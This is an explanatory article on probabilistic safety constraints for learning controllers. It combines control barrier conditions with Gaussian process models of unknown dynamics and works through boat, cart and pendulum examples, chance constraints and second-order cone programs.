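# Probabilistic safety constraints for exploration with Gaussian process models and control barrier conditions

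## What is a control barrier condition, and what does a Gaussian process add to it?

A probabilistic safety constraint is a rule for controlling a machine whose behaviour the designer knows only in part. Before applying an action, the controller (the program that sends commands to the machine) computes the probability that the action satisfies a safety condition, and blocks the action if that probability is too low. One such rule combines two older tools, a control barrier condition from control theory and a Gaussian process from statistics. The control barrier condition reduces the safety of an action to a single inequality, and the Gaussian process supplies a probability distribution over the unknown physics inside that inequality. Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) joined the two for a machine that learns its own dynamics while it runs, in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned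 High Relative Degree System Dynamics*. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*.

A controller needs such a rule because it can learn how a machine responds to an action only by taking that action or a similar one. Until then, it has to evaluate the action with a model that may be wrong. If the model classifies an unsafe action as safe, the controller gets the data that would correct the model only when the accident happens. A controller that takes only actions it has already tried avoids such accidents, but its model never improves. Engineers can avoid the problem by identifying the dynamics offline or writing the model by hand. Khojasteh and colleagues wanted to do neither, because hand-designed models are brittle when conditions change.

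### The safe set and the barrier condition

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. The action u is the input that the controller applies. The theory deals with control-affine systems, whose state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The drift f gives the motion of the state when the action is zero, and the input gain g converts the action into motion. Both may depend on the state in a complicated way, but the action enters linearly, and much of what follows depends on this linearity.

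One example is a small boat in a channel. Its state is one number, the distance x in metres that it has travelled downstream. The action u is its speed through the water, and f(x) is the speed of the current at x. The two speeds add, so g = 1 and ẋ = f(x) + u. The boat must not cross a line at 10 metres because there is a weir further down.

The designer describes what is safe with a function h that is zero or more at safe states and negative elsewhere. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the boat, h(x) = 10 − x, the distance left before the line. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the field, call a controlled system safe if this set is forward invariant: a system that starts in the set stays in it. The definition concerns whole trajectories, which is awkward for a controller that has to pick an action now. The control barrier condition,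 CBC for short, replaces it with a test on the present state and the proposed action:

CBC(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇h(x) describes how h changes as the state moves. By the chain rule, its product with f(x) + g(x)u is ḣ, the rate at which h changes in time under the action u. The designer picks α, a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality is then ḣ ≥ −α(h), so the action may reduce h, but no faster than α(h). If every state in a region containing the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies this inequality, h is a control barrier function.

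The simplest α is a straight line, α(r) = γr with γ > 0, which *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) describes as the most common choice. With it, a short calculation shows why the condition works. If ḣ + γh ≥ 0 at all times, then the quantity e^(γt)h(t) has the derivative e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which is never negative, so it cannot fall below its starting value h(0). Hence

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt),

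and a system that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 never reaches a negative h. Take γ = 0.5 per second for the boat. Eight metres from the line it may move downstream at up to 4 metres per second relative to the bank; at two metres the limit is 1 metre per second, at twenty centimetres it is 0.1, and on the line itself it is zero. A larger γ permits a faster approach with harder braking at the end.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves safety for a curved α in two lines. On the boundary, h = 0, so α(h) = 0 and the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0. The safe set is then invariant by a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The result requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. (With h = x³ and a state that moves steadily to the left, ḣ is zero at x = 0, yet the state leaves the set.) It also requires the controller to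 be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state; otherwise the equation of motion may lack a unique solution. Under these requirements, any controller that keeps the CBC at zero or more keeps the system safe. The learned versions build on this sufficient condition.

Nagumo's theorem constrains ḣ only on the boundary, whereas a control barrier condition constrains it elsewhere too. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, explain this choice by comparing it with the alternatives. A controller that intervenes only at the boundary has to switch abruptly there, and its action can chatter. Earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would forbid the boat from moving downstream at all, even from eight metres away. The term α(h) relaxes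 this requirement in the interior and tightens it smoothly towards the boundary.

The condition is also not very restrictive in principle. The survey by Ames and colleagues shows that when the safe set is closed and bounded and the gradient condition holds, if any controller keeps the set invariant, then h is a control barrier function on it for some α. But a particular choice of α may still be too strict. A designer who fixes γ = 0.5 rules out a boat that approaches at 1.5 metres per second from two metres away and brakes hard, although it might well stop in time. A negative CBC therefore means that the guarantee no longer holds, though an accident may still be avoided.

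The condition tolerates some error in the model. Outside the safe set h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the same inequality pushes h back up towards zero. Xu and colleagues used this to show that under a sufficiently small disturbance the state settles in a slightly enlarged set, whose size grows with the disturbance. Suppose the boat's controller underestimates the current by at most 0.1 metres per second. Then the true rate satisfies ḣ ≥ −0.5h − 0.1, and h can fall no lower than −0.2, so the boat may drift up to 0.2 metres past the line. If the error is 0.8 metres per second, it may drift up to 1.6 metres past. A small model error therefore leads to a small overshoot, but bounding the overshoot requires knowing how large the error can be.

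### Correcting a desired action when the dynamics are known

Suppose for now that f and g are known exactly. The machine usually has a controller already, one that pursues a goal and takes no account of safety. Call its output the desired action û. The survey by Ames and colleagues gives a way to correct it as little as possible: at each state, choose the action u that

minimises ‖u − û‖² subject to CBC(x, u) ≥ 0.

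This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. The constraint is linear because the action enters the dynamics linearly, so the actions that pass the test fill one side of a flat boundary in the space of actions. If û lies on the permitted side, the program returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns the nearest point on the boundary. Suppose the boat is at 8 metres in a current of 0.8 metres per second, with a desired speed through the water of 0.7. Its CBC is −(0.8 + 0.7) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the program cuts the speed to 0.2, which brings the CBC to zero.

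Xu and colleagues gave a formula for the solution when û = 0, there is one barrier constraint, and the size of the action is unlimited. They also proved that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz, as the safety theorem requires, if f, g, α and the gradient of h are locally Lipschitz and the action affects ḣ at every state. If the action doesn't affect ḣ, as when it sets a force and h depends only on position, the choice of action can't change the result of the test, and the test needs a different form.

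The same program can include a second objective. In adaptive cruise control, an example that both 2016 papers use, the driver wants a set speed and a minimum gap to the car ahead. Ames, Xu and colleagues treat the gap as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, which the program may violate at a penalty. When a slower car appears ahead, the controller drops below the set speed to keep the gap.

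Limits on the action are a more serious complication. If the boat can reverse at no more than 0.5 metres per second and the current at the line is 0.8 metres per second, no command can hold it there, so h(x) = 10 − x is not a control barrier function for that boat. The designer must look for a smaller safe set. One construction in the 2019 survey starts from a fixed evasive manoeuvre, such as full reverse, and assigns each state the lowest value of h that the machine would reach if it began the manoeuvre there. Computing this value requires predicting the whole manoeuvre, and therefore good knowledge of the dynamics.

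Barrier-function control was first developed for systems with known models. Researchers in the 2000s used barrier certificates, which are closely related to Nagumo's condition, to verify systems without a free input. Ames, Xu and colleagues later set out the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) together with the quadratic program. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns the use of this approach on the VISTA F-16 jet. Work combining the approach with learned dynamics dates from the late 2010s. According to Khojasteh and colleagues' review of earlier work, Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt used a Gaussian process in 2018 to model the unknown part of a quadrotor's dynamics. In 2019, Fan and co-workers learned the drift of a system by several Bayesian methods, but assumed the input gain was known and invertible. Khojasteh and colleagues treated both f and g as unknown.

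### Gaussian process regression

When f is unknown, a controller cannot calculate the exact value of the CBC to compare it with zero. It could use a best guess for f, but the guess alone would not indicate how wrong it might be. Gaussian process regression provides both a guess and a measure of its uncertainty at every state, including states the machine has never visited. The formulas below come from the chapter *Regression* in the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006).

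A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the values of the function at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, determine it completely. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the function's value at any point before any data are observed. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. The covariance between two points is close to σ_f² when they are near each other and close to zero when they are far apart, so a measurement is informative mainly about nearby points.

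The distribution before any measurement is the prior. Suppose an experimenter then measures the function at n points and obtains values y, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_n². Conditioning the prior on these measurements gives the posterior, which is again a Gaussian process. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at a new point x* has

mean m(x*) = k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y,

variance s²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k*.

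K is the n-by-n matrix of covariances between the measured points, I is the identity matrix, and k* lists the covariances between x* and each measured point. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the measurements.

With a single measurement, these formulas can be worked out by hand. Suppose the prior for the unknown current in the boat's channel has a mean of zero, σ_f = 1 metre per second and ℓ = 2 metres. At x = 6 metres the boat measures its speed over the ground, subtracts its speed through the water, and gets a current of 0.8 metres per second, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The posterior mean at x* is then 0.8 × k/1.01, and the variance is 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the prior covariance between the current at x* and at 6 metres.

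| Position (m) | Covariance k with the current at 6 m | Posterior mean (m/s) | Posterior standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The column of means is misleading. The means fall towards zero near the weir because the prior mean is zero and the measurement has less influence with distance, but a real current might well speed up there. According to the last column, a true current of 1.2 metres per second at 9 metres would be only about one standard deviation above the mean, so the model would not treat it as unusual.

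The variance depends on where measurements are taken, but not on the measured values y. This is useful for exploration because a planner can compute how much a measurement will reduce uncertainty before taking it. If the boat moves forward to 7 metres and measures again, the standard deviation at 8 metres drops from 0.80 to 0.34, whatever the measured value. By repeating short steps like this, a machine can cautiously extend the region where its model has low uncertainty.

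All these figures depend on the kernel. Doubling ℓ to 4 metres cuts the standard deviation at 9 metres from 0.95 to 0.66 with no new measurements, so assuming too much smoothness gives a smaller standard deviation than the data justify.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the chance constraint

The posterior variance measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function f. More data reduce it; a hundred measurements at the same spot would bring the standard deviation there down to about 0.01 metres per second. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as gusts of wind that push the boat, which more data cannot remove. If gusts add a random 0.1 metres per second to the boat's velocity, its velocity a moment from now is uncertain by at least that much, however well the average current is known.

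Khojasteh and colleagues model only epistemic uncertainty in the dynamics. They treat f and g as fixed but unknown functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with no random disturbance acting on the motion. The measurements of ẋ may still contain noise, which Dhiman and colleagues model as Gaussian and independent across time steps. If the expected CBC of an action stays above the required level while the posterior variance shrinks to zero, the probability that the action satisfies the condition tends to one, and the method reduces to the known-dynamics case. If random disturbances such as wind gusts did act on the system, this limit would overstate that probability.

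With a distribution over the dynamics in hand, the barrier condition becomes a statement about probability. The CBC is linear in f and g, so a Gaussian posterior for them (Khojasteh and colleagues model the two jointly) makes the CBC of any proposed action a Gaussian random variable. A chance constraint is a requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability:

P(CBC(x, u) ≥ 0) ≥ p,

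where the designer picks p, for instance 0.99. An admitted action is one that satisfies this constraint at the current state. In the controller that Khojasteh and colleagues propose, the chance constraint takes the place of CBC ≥ 0 in the optimisation, with a small margin above zero to cover the time until the next check.

The boat example shows why the mean estimate alone is not enough. At 8 metres, after the single measurement at 6, the mean estimate of the current is 0.48 metres per second. A controller that treated this estimate as exact would accept any speed through the water up to 0.52. But at 0.52 the CBC is a Gaussian variable with mean zero, so under the model the condition fails with probability one half. If the current is really 0.8, the CBC is −0.32. A quadratic program tends to choose such an action, because whenever it overrides the desired action it returns one on the limit.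 The chance constraint keeps the action back from that limit by a margin that grows with the posterior standard deviation, so the boat must leave the largest margin where it has measured least.

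## How does measured motion become a probability for the barrier condition?

The boat in the channel could measure the current directly because its controller knew the input gain. Suppose the propeller is now worn, so that a commanded speed u moves the boat through the water at g(x)u, where g is unknown. At 6 metres, the controller commands 0.5 metres per second and measures a speed of 1.3 over the ground. This reading fits a current of 0.8 and a perfect propeller (g = 1), but it also fits a current of 1.05 and a propeller that delivers half the commanded speed (g = 0.5). To hold the boat in position, the controller would have to command 0.8 metres per second in reverse in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

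Each measurement of a control-affine system gives the sum f(x) + g(x)u for one state and one action, not f and g separately. Umlauft and Hirche (2019) point out in *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* that ordinary Gaussian process regression therefore doesn't apply directly, since it needs data points for the function it is to learn. The controller has to infer f and g by comparing motions under different actions at nearby states. A boat that always commands 0.5 metres per second can't separate the two, however many readings it collects.

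### Obtaining the rate of change

The regression uses the state, the action and the state's rate of change ẋ at each moment. Some machines have a sensor for ẋ. For machines without one, Dhiman and colleagues divide the difference between successive states by the time between them, which is accurate only if that time is short. Umlauft and Hirche do the same and treat the approximation error as measurement noise.

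Very short intervals, on the other hand, amplify position errors in the computed speed. If each position reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and readings come 0.1 seconds apart, the computed speed has an error of about 0.14 metres per second, and halving the interval doubles that error. Consecutive speed estimates also share a reading, so their errors are negatively correlated, but the regression treats them as independent. Dhiman and colleagues leave out these effects by assuming that the controller observes states and actions exactly and that only ẋ is noisy.

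### One matrix for the drift and the input gain

Let the state have n components and the action m. Khojasteh and colleagues put the drift and the input gain side by side in one matrix, F(x) = [f(x) g(x)], with n rows and 1 + m columns. If ū is the action with a 1 placed on top, ū = [1; u], the dynamics become

ẋ = F(x)ū.

The unknown is now a single matrix-valued function of the state, and each measurement is a known combination of its columns plus noise.

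Because the model learns F, the posterior mean of ẋ is linear in ū whatever the data are, and so is the mean of the CBC. A model that treated ẋ as one unknown function of the pair (x, u), with a squared exponential kernel on both, would lose this property. Its posterior mean would be a sum of bumps in u centred on the actions already tried, and the estimated CBC would inherit that shape. The actions that satisfy the condition could then form two separate ranges, and the quadratic program would no longer apply. A measurement at u = 0.5 would also reveal almost nothing about u = −2. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a much better fit with a kernel that encodes the affine structure than with arbitrary kernels. Learning F saves computation as well, because the controller can compute the distribution of F once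 at the current state and then use it to evaluate any number of actions.

The method depends on the real dynamics being affine in the action. Sometimes a change of inputs makes them so. For example, the turning rate of a car-like vehicle is v tan(φ)/L, where v is its speed, φ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. This is not linear in v and φ together, so Dhiman and colleagues use v and z = v tan(φ) as the two inputs.

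### The matrix variate Gaussian process

A Gaussian process for F needs a covariance between any entry of F at one state and any entry at another. Khojasteh and colleagues build it from two smaller matrices:

vec(F(x)) ~ GP(vec(M₀(x)), B₀(x, x′) ⊗ A).

Here vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one vector, M₀ is the prior mean, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The covariance between entry (i, a) of F(x) and entry (j, b) of F(x′) is therefore entry (a, b) of B₀(x, x′) times entry (i, j) of A.

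The n-by-n matrix A describes how the components of the state vary together. If errors in a vehicle's modelled forward acceleration usually come with errors in its turning rate, A has a large entry for that pair. B₀ has 1 + m rows and columns and describes how the drift and the effects of the inputs vary together. It also determines how the covariance depends on the distance between x and x′. In the simplest version, B₀(x, x′) = Bκ(x, x′), where B is a fixed matrix and κ is an ordinary kernel such as the squared exponential.

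Because the prior multiplies the two factors, the ratio between the uncertainty of the drift and that of the input gain has to be the same in every row. This doesn't suit a pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity, because a motor torque acts directly only on the angular velocity. A designer would like to set the torque's direct effect on the angle to exactly zero and leave its effect on the angular velocity uncertain. No choice of A and B₀ can express this unless the whole first row of F is certain.

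Conditioning on k measurements uses the same Gaussian algebra as before. Let E be the matrix whose i-th column is the error of the prior prediction, ẋᵢ − M₀(xᵢ)ūᵢ. Let G be the k-by-k matrix with entries ūᵢᵀB₀(xᵢ, xⱼ)ūⱼ, and let C(x) have the columns B₀(x, xᵢ)ūᵢ. The posterior of F is then a Gaussian process with

mean M_k(x) = M₀(x) + E(G + σ²I)⁻¹C(x)ᵀ,

covariance B_k(x, x′) ⊗ A, where B_k(x, x′) = B₀(x, x′) − C(x)(G + σ²I)⁻¹C(x′)ᵀ.

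This version comes from Dhiman and colleagues. The main text of the 2019 paper has a plus sign before the second term of B_k, which would make uncertainty grow as data came in, but its appendix derives a minus sign. The 2019 formulas also lack the noise term σ²I.

The term σ²I depends on an assumption about the noise. Dhiman and colleagues require the covariance S of the noise in ẋ to be proportional to A, S = σ²A. The covariance of all the recorded rates, G ⊗ A + I ⊗ S, then simplifies to (G + σ²I) ⊗ A. As a result, the computer has to invert only a k-by-k matrix, and A cancels out of the posterior mean. The posterior also keeps the two-factor form of the prior, so it can serve as the prior for the next batch of data. If S is not proportional to A, the sum generally does not reduce to a single Kronecker product, and the posterior loses this form.

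Sensor noise need not follow this pattern physically. Suppose the pendulum has a precise gyroscope for its angular velocity, and the controller estimates the angular acceleration from noisy differences. A single σ² sets the same ratio of noise to prior uncertainty for both. If the real noise in the acceleration is larger than σ² times its entry in A, the regression gives those readings too much weight and underestimates the variance.

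### What one reading tells the boat

For the boat n = 1, so A is a single number, which we can set to 1, and the noise assumption adds no restriction. We give the current a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the gain a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with no prior correlation between them. The length-scale is still 2 metres and the noise 0.1 metres per second. After the reading of 1.3 at 6 metres, the current there has a posterior mean of 0.75 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26, and the gain has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Their correlation is −0.92, so if the current is stronger than estimated, the propeller is probably weaker than estimated.

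The sum is known much more precisely than its parts, but only for the action the boat has tried. At u = 0.5 the standard deviation of the boat's speed is 0.10 metres per second. With the engine off it is 0.26, and at u = −0.5, when the boat tries to back away from the weir, it is 0.49. Repeating the first measurement would hardly help, leaving standard deviations of 0.25 for the current and 0.49 for the gain. A second measurement in the same place at u = −0.5 would cut them to 0.07 and 0.14. The data therefore have to contain varied actions, which is why Dhiman and colleagues mix random torques into the desired action for their pendulum.

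### The distribution of the CBC

The CBC can now be written in terms of F:

CBC(x, u) = ∇h(x)ᵀF(x)ū + α(h(x)).

The jointly Gaussian entries of F enter linearly, so the CBC is Gaussian, and the matrix variate posterior supplies its mean and variance. For the mean, replace F with its posterior mean:

E[CBC] = ∇hᵀM_k(x)ū + α(h).

For its variance, start with the vector F(x)ū, the predicted rate of change. The covariance between its components i and j is the sum, over all pairs of columns a and b, of ūₐū_b times the matching entries of B_k and A. The entry of A is the same throughout the sum, so the covariance matrix of F(x)ū is the number ūᵀB_k(x, x)ū times A. Taking the product with ∇h on both sides gives

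Var[CBC] = (ūᵀB_k(x, x)ū)(∇hᵀA∇h).

This result is a lemma in both the 2019 and the 2020 paper. It holds when h has relative degree one, meaning that the action appears in the first time derivative of h. If the action appears only in a later derivative, the condition contains products of unknown functions and is no longer Gaussian. The first factor of the variance depends on the action and on how much data lie nearby. The second depends on how strongly h responds to the components of the state that are hard for the model to predict.

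The probability follows from the standard normal distribution function Φ:

P(CBC ≥ 0) = Φ(E[CBC]/√Var[CBC]).

These are the values for the boat at 8 metres after the single reading at 6 metres, again with h = 10 − x and α(h) = 0.5h.

| Commanded speed u (m/s) | Mean of the CBC | Standard deviation | Probability that CBC ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
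| −0.5 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Commanding more reverse raises the mean, but it also raises the standard deviation, because the unknown gain multiplies a larger number. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the action when only the drift is unknown, as in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026). If the gain were known to be 1, the standard deviation at 8 metres would be 0.80 for every action, and the probability in the last row would be 0.97.

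The mean is linear in the action and the variance is quadratic, so the standard deviation is the length of a vector that depends linearly on ū. A requirement on the probability therefore compares a linear expression with a length, which a second-order cone program can handle. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same form for models with a finite list of uncertain parameters instead of a Gaussian process. The probability is exact only if the prior is right, and the prior now includes B as well as the length-scale.

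### Independent processes and coregionalization

The simplest alternative gives each of the n(1 + m) entries of F its own independent Gaussian process. *Safe Learning-Based Control of Elastic Joint Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2022) does this, then combines the processes in each row. With a single input, the combined kernel for a row is k_f(x, x′) + u k_g(x, x′)u′, where k_f and k_g are the kernels of the drift and the gain. Umlauft and Hirche use such a composite kernel, as does *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024). *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes the same approach, fitting one process with an affine kernel to each output component.

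Entries in the same row that are independent in the prior become correlated once the model is conditioned on data, as the correlation of −0.92 for the boat shows. This approach leaves out correlation between rows, which can matter for safety. Suppose h depends equally on two components of the state, so that ∇h = (1, 1), and both have unit variance. If they are independent, ∇hᵀA∇h = 2. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 3.6, and the independent model understates the standard deviation of the CBC by about a quarter. If their correlation is −0.8, it is 0.4, and the independent model is far too cautious.

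A coregionalization model has covariance Σκ(x, x′), where Σ is a full matrix with a row and a column for every entry of F. It can represent any pattern of correlation between the entries, including the pendulum's zero, but Σ has (1 + m)²n² entries to estimate. Its posterior no longer has the form of a matrix times a kernel, and training requires inverting a kn-by-kn matrix. The table counts every entry of the covariance matrices, including those duplicated by symmetry, and omits kernel parameters.

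| Model | Pendulum (n = 2, m = 1) | Car-like vehicle (n = 3, m = 2) | System with n = 12, m = 4 | Training cost for k measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent processes | 4 | 9 | 60 | k³ for each row |
| Matrix variate | 8 | 18 | 169 | k³ |
| Coregionalization | 16 | 81 | 3,600 | k³n³ |

The factor n³ is 8 for the pendulum and 1,728 for the system with twelve state components. Even without this factor, a computation that scales as k³ can be too slow for a machine that learns while it moves. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) describes the exact computation as often prohibitive in that setting.

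Dhiman and colleagues call the coregionalization model the more expressive of the two. It is more expressive than the simple version of the other model, B₀ = Bκ, which is the special case Σ = B ⊗ A. But with the general B₀(x, x′), the drift can have a short length-scale and the input gain a long one, which a single shared kernel does not allow. This would suit a boat whose current changes every few metres while its propeller behaves much the same everywhere.

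### The comparison on a pendulum

Dhiman and colleagues tested the models on a simulated pendulum of unit mass and length, driven by random torques. They split the samples at random into training and test data, and fitted the matrix variate and coregionalization models with a squared exponential kernel. They also fitted a version of each with diagonal covariance matrices, to approximate independent processes. They repeated the evaluation 30 times and plotted the median error, with bars from the second to the ninth decile.

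Their error measure weights each mistake by the uncertainty that the model reported:

error = √( (1/|T|) Σ ‖K_k(x, x)^(−1/2) vec(M_k(x) − F(x))‖² ),

where the sum runs over the |T| states in the test set and K_k is the posterior covariance of vec(F). The matrix variate model was significantly faster than the coregionalization model and about as accurate. Both had a lower median error than their diagonal versions. A simulation of the car-like vehicle gave the same ordering.

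The speed result matches the k³ and k³n³ scaling of computation time, and the difference should be larger in systems bigger than these two. The accuracy result is harder to interpret because the measure divides by the predicted uncertainty, so a model can lower its error through better predictions or just larger variances. If the predicted covariance were exactly right, the error would be close to the square root of the number of entries in F, which is 2 for the pendulum and 3 for the vehicle. A value well above that indicates overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence in a safety constraint, so the measure is relevant here. But the diagonal models' higher error doesn't by itself show that their mean predictions were worse.

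### Learning the barrier's rate of change directly

A controller that has to check only one condition doesn't need to learn F. In *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020) start from an approximate model and learn one scalar, the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of a function that measures the distance from a target state. This difference is affine in the action, and their kernel again gives a mean linear in the action and a variance quadratic in it. *Pointwise Feasibility* applies the same kernel to the corresponding error for a barrier function.

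Castañeda and colleagues object that regression on the full dynamics scales poorly with the dimension of the state. This applies more to coregionalization than to the matrix variate model, whose main computation, inverting a k-by-k matrix, is the same as for a single scalar function. Their method needs neither A nor the assumption that the noise is proportional to A, but its regression is specific to one function h. A vehicle that meets a second obstacle therefore needs a second regression, with targets recomputed from the stored motion, whereas a posterior for F gives the mean and variance of the CBC for any h whose gradient the controller can compute.

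## How does the constraint admit or reject an action?

At each check, the controller has a mean and a standard deviation for the CBC of any action it might take. It compares the probability that the CBC is large enough with a threshold p̃:

P(CBC(x, u) ≥ ζ) ≥ p̃.

The small margin ζ covers the time until the next check. The threshold p̃ is slightly higher than the probability the designer wants for the whole interval up to that check, because the smoothness bound used to set the interval's length can fail.

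### From a probability to an inequality

Write μ for the mean of the CBC under a given action and s for its standard deviation. The CBC is Gaussian, so it falls below ζ with probability Φ((ζ − μ)/s). The constraint limits this probability to 1 − p̃:

Φ((ζ − μ)/s) ≤ 1 − p̃.

Φ is an increasing function, so applying its inverse to both sides preserves the inequality. The normal distribution is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p̃) = −Φ⁻¹(p̃). Multiplying both sides by −s then gives the test:

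μ − ζ ≥ c(p̃)s, where c(p̃) = Φ⁻¹(p̃).

The multiplier c(p̃) is the standard normal quantile at p̃, which is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. Dhiman and colleagues write it in the equivalent form √2 erf⁻¹(2p̃ − 1). An action passes if its mean CBC exceeds the margin by at least c(p̃) standard deviations.

At p̃ = 0.5 the multiplier is zero, so the standard deviation drops out and the test becomes μ ≥ ζ. The test then treats an action the controller has never tried the same as one it has tried often, if both have the same μ. For p̃ below 0.5 the multiplier is negative and greater uncertainty makes an action easier to admit, which is why Dhiman and colleagues require a p̃ of at least 0.5.

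With exactly known dynamics and ζ = 0, the test reduces to CBC ≥ 0, whatever the value of p̃, because s is zero. (The derivation divides by s, but the final inequality also holds in this case.)

### An example with one state and one action

A cart moves along a track and must not pass x = 1 metre, so h = 1 − x. Let α(h) = h. The cart is at x = 0.6, where h = 0.4, and the action u is a commanded velocity in metres per second. The posterior at this position gives the drift f a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It gives the input gain g a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, independent of the drift. The gradient of h is −1, so

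CBC = 0.4 − f − gu,

with mean 0.2 − u and variance 0.2² + 0.1²u². With ζ = 0.05 and p̃ = 0.95, an action passes if

0.15 − u ≥ 1.645 √(0.04 + 0.01u²).

For u = 0, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.329, so the controller rejects the action. Its mean CBC of 0.2 is well above the margin, but the probability of reaching the margin is only 77%. For u = −0.2, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.331, so the controller admits the action, which has a 96% probability of reaching the margin.

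The largest admissible u makes the two sides equal. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with roots at −0.180 and 0.489. Only −0.180 solves the original equation, because the left side is negative at u = 0.489. The controller therefore admits every u up to −0.180. At this limit, the cart has to cancel almost all of the expected drift, which leaves an expected velocity of 0.02 metres per second.

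Suppose more measurements cut the standard deviation of f to 0.05 and that of g to 0.02. Real data would also shift the means, but this example keeps them fixed to isolate the effect of the smaller uncertainty. The limit rises to 0.068, and the cart may now approach the end of the track at an expected 0.27 metres per second. With exact knowledge of the dynamics, the limit would be 0.15, or 0.2 without the margin.

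The choice of p̃ changes the limit as follows.

| Threshold p̃ | Multiplier c | Largest admitted u before the new data | Largest admitted u after the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0.842 | −0.018 | 0.108 |
| 0.95 | 1.645 | −0.180 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | −0.321 | 0.034 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | −0.486 | −0.005 |

Because c multiplies s, a strict threshold lowers the limit much less once the model is accurate. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99.9% lowers the limit by 0.31 metres per second before the new data and by 0.07 after them.

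### Replacing an action that fails

An exploration policy proposes an action û at each check. For their pendulum, Khojasteh and colleagues used a policy that starts with random torques and turns increasingly to a fixed strategy. The probability of a random torque falls from 1 to 0.01 over 100 steps. The controller evaluates the posterior at the current state and applies the test to û. If û fails, the controller replaces it with the nearest action that passes, as it would with known dynamics:

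minimise ‖R(u − û)‖ subject to μ(u) − ζ ≥ c(p̃)s(u).

It then applies the result, records the motion, updates the posterior and starts again. If no action passes, it needs a fallback.

Before the new data, the cart's controller would replace a proposed action of 0 or 0.5 with −0.18 and leave −0.3 unchanged. After the new data, it accepts 0 and reduces 0.5 to 0.068.

This replacement makes the training data less varied. If the policy proposes velocities uniformly between −1 and 1, the controller initially turns 59% of the proposals into the same action, −0.18. Repeating one action does little to separate the drift from the input gain. Drawing new proposals until one passes would keep more variety, but it could take many draws when few actions pass.

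When an action has several components, the matrix R determines how much each one counts in finding the "nearest" action. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (Long, Dhiman et al., 2022) uses weights of 10 for a wheeled robot's forward speed and 3 for its turning rate. These weights penalize slowing down more than turning, so the robot tends to steer around an obstacle instead of braking.

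### The second-order cone program

For a single input, solving a quadratic equation gives the limit. For several inputs the controller needs an optimisation program, and it has to solve the program at every check. The formulas for the mean and variance of the CBC put the test into a convenient form. Let

e = M_k(x)ᵀ∇h(x) + [α(h(x)); 0] and V = √(∇hᵀA∇h) Lᵀ,

where L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = B_k(x, x). Then the mean is eᵀū and the standard deviation is the length ‖Vū‖. The nearest passing action solves

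minimise y subject to

‖R(u − û)‖ ≤ y,

eᵀū − ζ ≥ c(p̃)‖Vū‖.

This is a second-order cone program, in which each constraint requires a linear expression to be at least as large as the length of a vector. The extra variable y is needed because the standard form has a linear objective. Minimising a length gives the same action as minimising its square, so with c = 0 the program reduces to the quadratic program used when the controller treats the model as exact.

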